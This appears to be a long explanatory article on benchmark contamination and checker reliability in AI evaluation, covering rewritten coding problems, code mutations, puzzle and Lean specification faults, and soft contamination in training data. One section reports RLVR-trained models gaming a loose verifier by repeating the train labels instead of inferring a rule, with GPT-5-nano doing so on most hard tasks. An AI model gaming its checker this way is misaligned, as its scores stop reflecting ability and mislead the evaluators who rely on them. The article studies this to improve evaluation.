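An evaluator has to change a problem to find out whether a model can write a program it has not seen. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, ICML 2025) separates a programming problem into its algorithm and its context, and changes only the context. In one HumanEval problem, the function has to return the sum and the product of a list of whole numbers. In a new version, the numbers are a patient's health measurements, and the function has to return two risk indicators, which are again the sum and the product.

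Claude 3.5 Sonnet produces each version in four steps. It proposes a scenario, such as fraud detection at a bank, and assigns each input a meaning within it. It then rewrites the problem in one to three sentences without changing its difficulty or the method needed to solve it. Finally, it judges whether the old and new descriptions mean the same thing and whether the original reference solution still solves the problem. If it answers no to either, the process starts again. The new version can therefore use the original reference solution and tests.

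With 50 scenarios and 50 contexts for each, a problem has 2,500 possible settings. If an evaluator draws ten, the chance that any two are the same is about 1.8%. The wording also changes far more than in ordinary paraphrasing. On a scale of textual overlap where an identical copy scores 1, the new versions of HumanEval problems scored 0.17 against the originals, compared with 0.82 when only individual words were replaced. But all 2,500 settings use the same algorithm, just as the millions of texts from the pencil template shared a few thousand calculations.

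Chen and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning small models on leaked benchmark problems. They also introduced DyPass@k, which works like pass@k except that each of the n attempts uses a different version of the problem. The table gives the percentages for k = 3.

| Model | Original, clean | Original, contaminated | New stories, clean | New stories, contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
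| Llama-3.2-1B | 22 | 82 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35 | 88 | 31 | 24 |

Contamination raised the scores on the original problems by 60 and 53 points but gave no visible advantage on the new stories. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, by contrast, models kept most of their advantage from leaked mathematics questions when the questions were reworded. A new story changes much more of the text than a rewording does, which may be why these small models couldn't use what they had memorised.

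The contaminated models did worse than the clean ones on the new stories, so the fine-tuning seems to have damaged their general ability. That damage could hide some remaining benefit from recall. Measuring performance on leaked and unleaked problems separately, as Opoku and Banahene did, would distinguish the two effects.

Chen and colleagues also compared scores on the original and new problems for a dozen models that they had not contaminated. Most scores lay close to a straight line, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% confidence interval on both HumanEval and MBPP. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on both. With 12 independent models, at least one would fall outside such an interval by chance 46% of the time. Falling outside on both benchmarks is stronger evidence, though the benchmarks are similar, so the two results aren't independent.

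The new problems may also be harder. At k = 3, CodeLlama-13B fell from 48% to 37%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72% to 64%. Memorisation could explain part of these drops, but Chen and colleagues found that some rewrites contained unnecessary information that could confuse a reader. In a manual check, 95% of the rewrites by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the original problem, compared with 83% of those by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku.

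Giving a task a new story does not stop a model from using a memorised solution. A model that recognises "list the patients' waiting times from shortest to longest" as sorting can reproduce a memorised sorting function, which will pass every test. The original and reworded tasks are what Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) call functionally identical, because their solutions are interchangeable. Their paper, *TRACER*, treats this as the most serious of three kinds of overlap between training data and a benchmark.

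Di and colleagues also show that strong models can recognise these pairs when asked to. Their system puts task descriptions into a standard format and has a language model classify the overlap. GPT-5 did this with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.91 out of 1. Comparing two tasks side by side is easier than recalling one of them from training, but the result suggests that findings from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters may not hold for frontier models.

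### The same program in different code

Some benchmarks test how well a model understands a program it is given. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of a short Python function for a given input. In the version of CodeNet used here, it translates a Python program into Java. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (NeurIPS 2025), Guan, Yuan and colleagues rewrite the programs in such benchmarks without changing their behaviour.

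There are five kinds of change to the programs. Two rename the variables, one to var1, var2 and so on, and the other to random letters. The third replaces a constant with a calculation, so that 5 becomes 7 − 2. The fourth turns "for" loops into "while" loops, and the fifth adds a condition that is always true. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on CRUXEval for four of the ten models. The last column combines the changes to loops and constants with random variable names.

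| Model | Original | Names: var1, var2 | Constants unfolded | Loops changed | Three changes combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 65.5 | 63.6 | 40.3 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 51.8 | 34.5 | 47.6 | 31.3 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 33.1 | 12.4 | 21.5 | 31.4 | 12.1 |

Renaming variables changes much of the text but adds no steps, and it lowered accuracy by only about 2 points for three of these models. Unfolding constants lowered accuracy by 19 to 25 points for the same three. If recall of familiar text were the main cause of the drops, renaming should have had a larger effect. Unfolding a constant adds a calculation, so a model that had never seen CRUXEval would probably lose accuracy too.

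Guan and colleagues also report that altering the programs changes how models rank. On the original CodeNet programs, the three Qwen2.5-Coder models rank by size, with 32B scoring 92.7%, 14B 86.3% and 7B 84.1%. With new loops, constants and random names, 14B moves ahead of 32B, by 58.9% to 58.2%. With added conditions, unfolded constants and renamed variables, the order reverses, with 7B at 73.6%, 14B at 69.9% and 32B at 63.7%. Guan and colleagues see this as a possible sign of contamination, since CodeNet's translation benchmark came out a month before Qwen2.5-Coder's data collection ended.

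These rankings seem to be based on small samples. With five answers per program, the published percentages are consistent with 56 programs for the first combination and 93 for the second, compared with 200 in the original benchmark. If those counts are right, 14B overtook 32B by two answers out of 280. The complete reversal is harder to explain by chance, but the rewritten set would also contain different programs from the original, probably because some programs had no constant or condition to change. On CRUXEval, the three models kept their original order under all three combinations.

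Guan and colleagues tested resistance to contamination by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on CRUXEval for 20 passes through the data. The model's score on the original benchmark roughly tripled, but its score on the programs with new loops, constants and random names barely changed. The other two combinations offered less protection, and Guan and colleagues describe the rewritten benchmarks overall as moderately affected.

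Some recall could still help because rewriting the code changes neither the input nor the correct output. In one CRUXEval item, the input is a list of three lists, and the answer is the first of them, [395, 666, 7, 4]. A model that has memorised this answer can produce it from the numbers in the input without using the rewritten code. The evaluator could prevent this by changing the numbers, running the program and recording the new output. New inputs would not help with translation tasks, because a memorised Java version of the original program gives the same outputs as the rewritten program on any input.

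The rewrites also need testing. In the loop change that Guan and colleagues print, the counter increases at the end of each pass. A "continue" statement, which skips to the next pass, would also skip that increase, and the loop might never end. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) describes a simple safeguard, running every rewritten program against the original's tests. Running both versions on generated inputs would be a stronger check.

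In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They made increasingly strong changes to the prompts, all small enough that a person would ignore them, and scored each model's sensitivity by its largest fall in performance from one level of change to the next. StarCoder was highly sensitive on some benchmarks, scoring up to 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems that was part of its training data. QwenCoder scored below 0.4 on most benchmarks.

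The known exposure makes memorisation a plausible explanation for StarCoder's result, but Djiré and colleagues caution that high sensitivity can also mean the model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered version. They take low sensitivity on Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs, as a sign that models generalise from it instead of memorising it. However, De Koning and colleagues found signs of memorisation on the same bugs, and low sensitivity can also mean the model recognised an item despite a small change.

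### Changing what the program has to do

A memorised program fails when the task requires different behaviour. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) gives an early example from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Codex wrote a correct program to print the sum of the elements in a set, then wrote the same program when asked for the product. It failed 17 of 20 altered problems, often by solving the original problem instead.

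Fresh inputs also help here. If the only test for the new problem were the set {1, 2, 3}, the old program would pass, because the sum and the product are both 6. Testing it on a few random sets would show that it solves the wrong problem.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this systematically in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They used GPT-5 to change one piece of logic in each reference solution, such as a constraint or the way the program transforms its data, and to write a new description that resembled the old one. For comparison, they also used it to reword the original problems without changing the task. The table gives the average relative drop, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses.

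| Benchmark | Reworded, same task | One piece of logic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench (harder tasks) | 5.4% | 45.9% |

Four programmers compared the difficulty of the original and changed problems. They judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs to be similar, and the rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. So greater difficulty, at least as people perceive it, is unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy. Larger models adapted well to the simpler tasks. Llama-3.1-70B lost nothing on MBPP+ but lost 37% of its accuracy on BigCodeBench.

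Failing a changed task doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how closely each answer resembled the original solution, and multiplied the average similarity by the relative drop in performance to get an index of what they call harmful memorisation. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on part of BigCodeBench, the index rose from 0.07 to 0.18 on the tasks they had left out. The model had become more likely to fall back on familiar kinds of solution, which can produce the same errors as recalling a particular answer.

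## When does a rule-based check give the wrong verdict?

Scores on fresh items depend on the checker, which can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance passes an answer that is wrong, or that a model could produce without the ability under test. A false rejection fails a sound answer. If a is the share of answers that are really right, r the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

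reported score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model answers 60% of items correctly, and the checker rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 15% of the wrong ones. The reported score is 54% + 6% = 60%, which is correct even though the checker gave the wrong verdict on 12% of the answers. The errors may not cancel when original and fresh items are compared. Mistakes in the original answer key can hide a gap between the two scores, and a checker that rejects right answers to the fresh items can create a gap unrelated to memorisation.

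### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied false acceptance in a test of inductive reasoning (inferring a general rule from examples). Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. In a two-train example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead gave answers like "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the labels in the question.

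Several rules can be equally correct, so the usual checker applies the model's answer to the trains in the question instead of comparing it with a stored answer. It tests only whether the resulting labels are correct, so both the rule and the list pass.

The remedy is to rename the objects and check the same answer again. Train 0 becomes t1, train 1 becomes t2, and their cars also get new names, but the colours and labels stay the same. The rule still works because t1 has a red car and t2 doesn't. The list fails because it has no entry for t1, which goes east. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones. This also catches lists written as rules, such as a GPT-5 answer stating that a train goes east if it has any of several named cars.

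The test had 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models trained without RLVR, which uses a checker's verdict as the reward, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The table covers the 250 tasks in the five hardest levels. Its last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the usual checker would have reported.

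| Model | Passed with both sets of names (%) | Passed only with the old names (%) | Score from the usual checker (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44 | 23.6 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23 | 7.2 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 73.6 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The usual checker would have ranked GPT-5-nano far above GPT-5 on these tasks, although it found a valid rule for only 3% of them.

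GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect that one small model. The link between shortcuts and RLVR is also weaker than the split between model families suggests. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the open models known to have been trained with RLVR, two versions of OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13.

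A training experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming checker. In the run with the usual checker, the rewards under the two checkers rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the renaming checker, they stayed together throughout. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the usual, looser checker probably caused the shortcuts. But this was one pair of runs with a fairly small model, and all the results come from the train tasks. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in other kinds of reasoning.

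This fault is different from memorisation, although changing the names can expose both. To look for a memorised answer, an evaluator changes the question and asks the model again. That wouldn't work here, because the labels are in the question. A model that lists trains would list the new names and pass, even if it had never seen the task before. Fresh items therefore don't protect against this fault unless the evaluator also applies the old answer to the renamed objects.

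Renaming can also miss answers that merely list the trains. A model could list them by their features instead of their names, for example "a train goes east if it has a red car and two short blue ones, or a long green one and no others". Such an answer would still pass after any renaming. To catch it, an evaluator could generate more trains, label them with the intended rule, and check whether the model's answer labels them correctly.

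Training with a loose checker doesn't always make a model exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on MBPP problems, using either the original tests or the extra tests from MBPP+ as the reward. Many programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra ones, but the share of such programs did not grow over 400 steps. The models had already made the same mistakes before training. On held-out problems, the two versions of the main model finished only 0.2 points apart. One possible reason for the contrast with the train tasks is that each faulty program passes the tests for only one problem, whereas a model can list the labels in every train task.

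### Puzzles with no solution

A well-known dispute about false rejection began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the Apple researchers behind GSM-Symbolic. The study tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a program can make larger or smaller, partly to avoid contaminated benchmarks. A simulator carried out the model's moves one by one and accepted the answer if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving skills that generalise.

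The argument that followed was mostly about two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

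Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the study used that boat for six or more pairs. A model that correctly replied that such a puzzle had no solution would have scored zero. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and, according to *Bluesky Thread* (2025), intended the comment as satire, but this objection was correct.

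The simulator had applied the rules correctly, but the specification was at fault because it allowed inputs that have no valid output. An exhaustive search for a solution would have revealed this. With six pairs, a program has to search at most 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to distribute twelve people and a boat between two banks. An evaluator can then drop the impossible puzzles, or keep some on purpose and accept "no solution" as the right answer, as EMemBench does with its unanswerable questions.

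Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs when they revised their paper, but kept their conclusion. They replied that most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. So the impossible puzzles made the results look worse at large sizes, but they don't explain the failures at small ones.

Lawsen's other main objection was that some answers were too long to write out in full. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens. A 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the study's limit of 64,000. Models sometimes stopped early, and their output gave the answer's length as the reason. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics.

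The token limit can't explain most of the failures. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves and at most about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models misjudged how many tokens they could use. But Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, which is a mistake whether or not the model would have finished the list. The revised study leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

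A model could pass the program test by writing the program from memory, just as it could recall a sorting function. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues note that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. Whether the simulator was right to reject an unfinished list depends on the purpose of the test. A correct program should count if the aim is to find out whether a model knows the method, but not if the aim is to see whether it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

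Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which suggests that length was not the whole problem. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because a boat for four makes even a very large puzzle easy. The Apple study didn't test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's success doesn't show that the models in that study could have done the same.

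A third puzzle, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The prompt required the shortest possible solution, but Lawsen points out that the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions might have spent its effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

### Specifications that leave something out

The rules in a specification can also be too weak, so that they allow wrong outputs. This matters most when a computer is supposed to prove that a program is correct. A proof written in Lean, a language for such proofs, establishes that the program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted.

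In the blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, Sergey and Yueyang Feng (2026) tested specifications from two benchmarks of verified programming, VERINA and CLEVER. They found that 13 of the 188 specifications from VERINA and 18 of the 104 from CLEVER were too weak, about 10% overall. The developers of both benchmarks acknowledged the problems, and VERINA's developers have corrected nearly all of theirs.

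One VERINA task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list and to return −1 if the number isn't there. The specification had a condition for results of 0 or more and another for −1, but none for lower numbers, so a program that always returned −2 would satisfy it. The specification also accepted 0 as the position of the number 0 in an empty list, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program looks up an element that doesn't exist.

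To find such faults, Sergey and Feng start with an input and its correct output and make three checks:

- **Admissibility:** the specification allows the input.
- **Soundness:** it accepts the correct output.
- **Uniqueness:** it rejects every other output.

A specification that fails soundness is too strict and will reject correct outputs, while one that fails uniqueness is too weak and will accept incorrect ones. For example, a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order and contain every element of the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], it accepts the correct output [1, 2, 3] but also the incorrect output [1, 2, 3, 10].

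No program can try every alternative to the correct output, and random ones are rarely close enough to it to be useful. In a CLEVER task, the output is a binary number with "db" at each end, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". A random string would almost never start and end with "db". Sergey and Feng instead make small changes to the correct output, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list. In this task, their method showed that the specification accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db" for the number 0.

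*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes a related technique in which the verifier has to prove, from the specification alone, that sorting [3, 1, 2] must give [1, 2, 3]. If the specification also allows other outputs, no such proof exists. This technique is more thorough than trying a sample of outputs, but Sergey and Feng found it much slower in Lean. Both methods need changes for tasks with several right answers, because a correct specification for those tasks should allow more than one output.

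A larger audit of CLEVER found many more faults. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents based on three different models work through all 161 problems. They judged the reference specification faulty in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

CLEVER also requires a model to write a formal specification from a task description and prove it equivalent to the reference. This check can reject a sound specification even when the reference is correct, because descriptions are often ambiguous. For example, "return the largest number in the list" doesn't specify what to return for an empty list. On the 80 problems with a sound reference, Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own specification a valid reading of the description in 76 cases but proved only 56 equivalent to the reference. The figure of 76 depends partly on the model's own judgement,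 though Sosso and colleagues also inspected its work for evident errors.

The equivalence check can also accept wrong answers. If two specifications each contain a contradiction, no program can satisfy either, so they are logically equivalent and the checker accepts the match.

### Testing the checker

Evaluators can test a checker by running it on answers they already know to be right or wrong, including some that are nearly right. For the sorting checker described earlier, they could take a correct output and swap two different numbers, drop one or repeat one, and the checker should reject all three results. The right answers should come in several forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 50%, because a checker that rejects some of them will score the model too low.

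In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026), Ray applied this method to the checkers used in RLVR. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics answers, calls to software tools and short programs, along with a strict version of each. A generator then altered known answers to produce right and wrong ones, and both versions marked them. Feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs to see where it fails is called fuzzing.

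The faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, mostly because it took the first number in the reply as the final answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and requiring a closer numerical match reduced it to zero. A check for contradictory final answers made no difference. The faulty checker for programs accepted 56% of the wrong ones, some of which printed the expected text instead of returning it. Ray planted the faults and designed the wrong answers to trigger them, so these rates don't measure how often real checkers fail. Planted faults are still useful for testing the set of test answers, because if a deliberately broken checker gives the right verdict on every test answer, the set needs more cases.

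Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the correct number but not as a properly marked final answer, so whether they should count as correct depends on the rules of the test. A stricter checker accepted all 40 right answers and none of the wrong ones. Its lower acceptance rate therefore came entirely from rejecting wrong answers, although Ray presents it as a drawback of strictness. Strictness may lead to right answers being rejected in other formats, since the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 replies, compared with 90 for math-verify.

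A third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. The set contained no right answers, whose rejection would have exposed the problem. A checker that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer, so evaluators need to measure the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, and count unreadable replies separately.

A small sample can miss an uncommon fault, so a checker may still be wrong in some cases even if the test finds no errors. Random inputs can extend the test with little effort when there is a second way to get the answer. For small puzzles, an exhaustive search can confirm each verdict, and for larger ones, two independently written checkers can mark the same replies.

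The stricter of two checkers isn't always right when they disagree. Zhang audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward from the original MBPP tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% of the programs were verifiably wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the other disagreements came from the tests themselves. An evaluator who treated every disagreement as a false acceptance would have greatly overestimated how often the original tests accepted wrong programs.

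## Do fresh items still measure ability after training on their generator?

Even with a correct specification and a sound checker, a fresh item can be misleading if the model has trained on its generator. A new seed prevents the model from relying on memorised answers, but the solution steps may stay the same, as they do in the pencil template. A model that has practised those steps thousands of times can work out every new answer and still do badly on problems it hasn't practised.

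### How new is a new question?

A question can be new to a model in its values, its structure or its kind of task. The table gives an example of each for a model trained only on the pencil template.

| What is new | Example | What success supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Mia has 7 boxes of 8 pencils instead of 4 boxes of 6 | The model did not recall the answer and can carry out the steps |
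| Structure | Each friend got 9 pencils; how many boxes did Mia start with? | The model can plan unfamiliar steps in a familiar kind of problem |
| Kind of task | Find the shortest route for delivering a box to every friend | The model's ability extends beyond the problems it practised |

How new a question is to a model depends as much on the model's training data as on the question. The route problem is new to a model trained only on word problems but routine for one trained on thousands of route puzzles. Evaluators often don't know whether the model they are testing has trained on such puzzles.

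Results can differ sharply between levels. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) found this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each problem gives the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asks for several inputs that produce a given output. For instance, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5, so 38 and 83 both become 33. Pang and Wang used RLVR to train the model on 18 such functions, always asking for two inputs.

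The model scored about 90% on six functions it had not seen. It still scored above 80% when the questions asked for three to six inputs. But all the training functions produced an output as long as the input, and accuracy fell to 6% on new functions that changed the length.

The model had learned a good method, working backwards through the function. It did this in 85% of its answers on the familiar kind of problem but in fewer than half on the three harder tests, where it often tried one string after another until it ran out of tokens. Pang and Wang then trained another copy on a mixture that included functions with exactly one valid input for each output. These problems were even less like the test, yet the new copy used the better method nearly twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate. So the first copy's failure didn't mean that such a model couldn't solve these problems,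 only that this copy hadn't learned when to use the method.

### Practice problems in a real training set

Developers can also unintentionally train models on a benchmark's problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates of test items in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written program that does the same.

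The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then found the training texts closest to each test question. They used language models to judge whether those texts were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of 468 competition problems from the website Codeforces.

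Standard filters missed nearly all of the duplicates. The most effective filter, OpenAI's search for shared 50-character strings, which it used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. But false matches can inflate the results of a search that needs only one match per problem. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated texts, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false duplicate among 100 of them. A stronger model rechecked every match, so the Codeforces figure depends on how accurate that second check was. The MBPP result is more secure, because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates.

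The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of 1,000 logic puzzles. The developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and have since corrected the error.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or reworked versions of the questions in one half, then tested it on the original questions in both. Recall could explain a gain on the half used for training (the seen half), but not a gain on the unseen half, unless the model's earlier training data included those questions.

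One benchmark was a set of 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, each a long story with two suspects. A generator produced the stories from logic trees, which set out the facts that identify the murderer. The researchers made semantic duplicates by generating new stories from the same trees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a related benchmark as a control.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
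| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 / 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same trees | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 / 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 / 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 / 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworked versions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

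On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the seen and the unseen stories, with a gap of less than 1 point between them. An evaluator who compared only the two halves would have concluded, roughly correctly, that the model had memorised nothing, but would have missed the effect of the training.

The training stories duplicated nothing in the unseen half, so even a perfect duplicate filter would have left them in. They still gave the model practice for the unseen questions. Filtering can prevent a model from recalling benchmark answers, but not from practising on other problems of the same kind.

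Some of the gain may have come from Olmo 3 learning how a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, works through a mystery, because Claude wrote out the reasoning for each training question. The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the existing training texts most similar to MuSR that weren't duplicates, and its score barely changed. But the search had found nothing like a MuSR mystery in that data, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of duplicates from that of ordinary practice on mysteries.

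Training on exact copies of half the ZebraLogic puzzles raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the unseen half. Training on paraphrases made little difference, and training on versions that also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. But many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data, so this split can't cleanly separate recall from practice.

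The MBPP results looked most like ordinary memorisation. Training on exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 points on the unseen half, and the second gain is within the range of chance. Training on reworked versions added 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively.

### How much practice would a model get by accident?

These experiments used concentrated doses of the benchmarks. To estimate a realistic dose, Spiesberger and colleagues returned to MBPP. Among the 0.1% of training texts closest to a question, about 40% were duplicates, which suggests that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four new versions of each of 125 MuSR stories.

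After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored higher on the unseen stories than models trained on ordinary examples alone, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the Olmo 3 gap arose because the score of the model trained on ordinary examples fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose short exercises resemble thousands of others online. It is less realistic for MuSR, since the search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries. The MuSR stories also made up 5% of the training mixture, a large share for one benchmark. The result therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark as widely imitated as MBPP, but it isn't evidence that this has happened to MuSR.

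### Is narrow improvement still improvement?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. It is unclear whether the MuSR gain fits this description, because the control was weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where guessing would earn about 24%. When a test is almost impossible for a model, its score may not rise even after the model has learned something useful. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, contains school science questions, so better logic might not raise scores there either. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend controls that come from the same field and on which the model scores well above chance.

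The best control was HumanEval, where the reworked versions raised the score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The gain carried over to another benchmark, though one whose problems are much like those in MBPP.

The paper also discusses the more basic objection that developers may not need models that generalise to unfamiliar problems if training can cover every common task. Improvement on unseen questions is real learning, however narrow, and a company that wants a model to sort its invoices should want the model to have practised on invoices. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, but want developers to state that their test questions resemble the training data. They also doubt that covering common tasks is equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

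The objection is persuasive when the test is the task people need done, but few people need a model to solve invented murder mysteries. MuSR is useful because a model that can follow a long story and draw the right conclusion ought to be good at other things too. Training on the mysteries may raise the score without improving those other abilities, which would make the score a worse measure of them.

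### Public generators as training material

Generators make this kind of practice easy and unlimited, and anyone can train a model on the same generators that an evaluator uses to test it. Stojanovski and colleagues built Reasoning Gym mainly for RLVR, and they argue that it removes concerns about memorisation because no two generated problems are identical. Their argument doesn't address practice on the same generators.

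Developers already train models on problem generators. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, lists Reasoning Gym among the sources for the model's reinforcement learning. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 generators of visual problems and cites several other large collections. A high score on fresh Reasoning Gym problems therefore means something different if the model trained on Reasoning Gym, and few companies publish enough about their training for an evaluator to tell whether it did.

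A faulty checker makes the problem worse. When Sileo and colleagues audited Reasoning Gym, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of its 105 tasks, including a scorer that gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. Training can't teach a model anything about a task scored this way, but the model will still get a perfect score on fresh items.

### Does practice on one generator help with another?

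If practice on any generator improved reasoning in general, it would matter less which generators a model had trained on. The evidence for such general improvement is mixed, and the effect seems to depend heavily on how varied the training problems are.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on one category of problems at a time. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, which the training also rewarded. When they held back one task from the category used for training, scores on that task rose by 2.0 to 11.7 points, but each test had only 50 problems.

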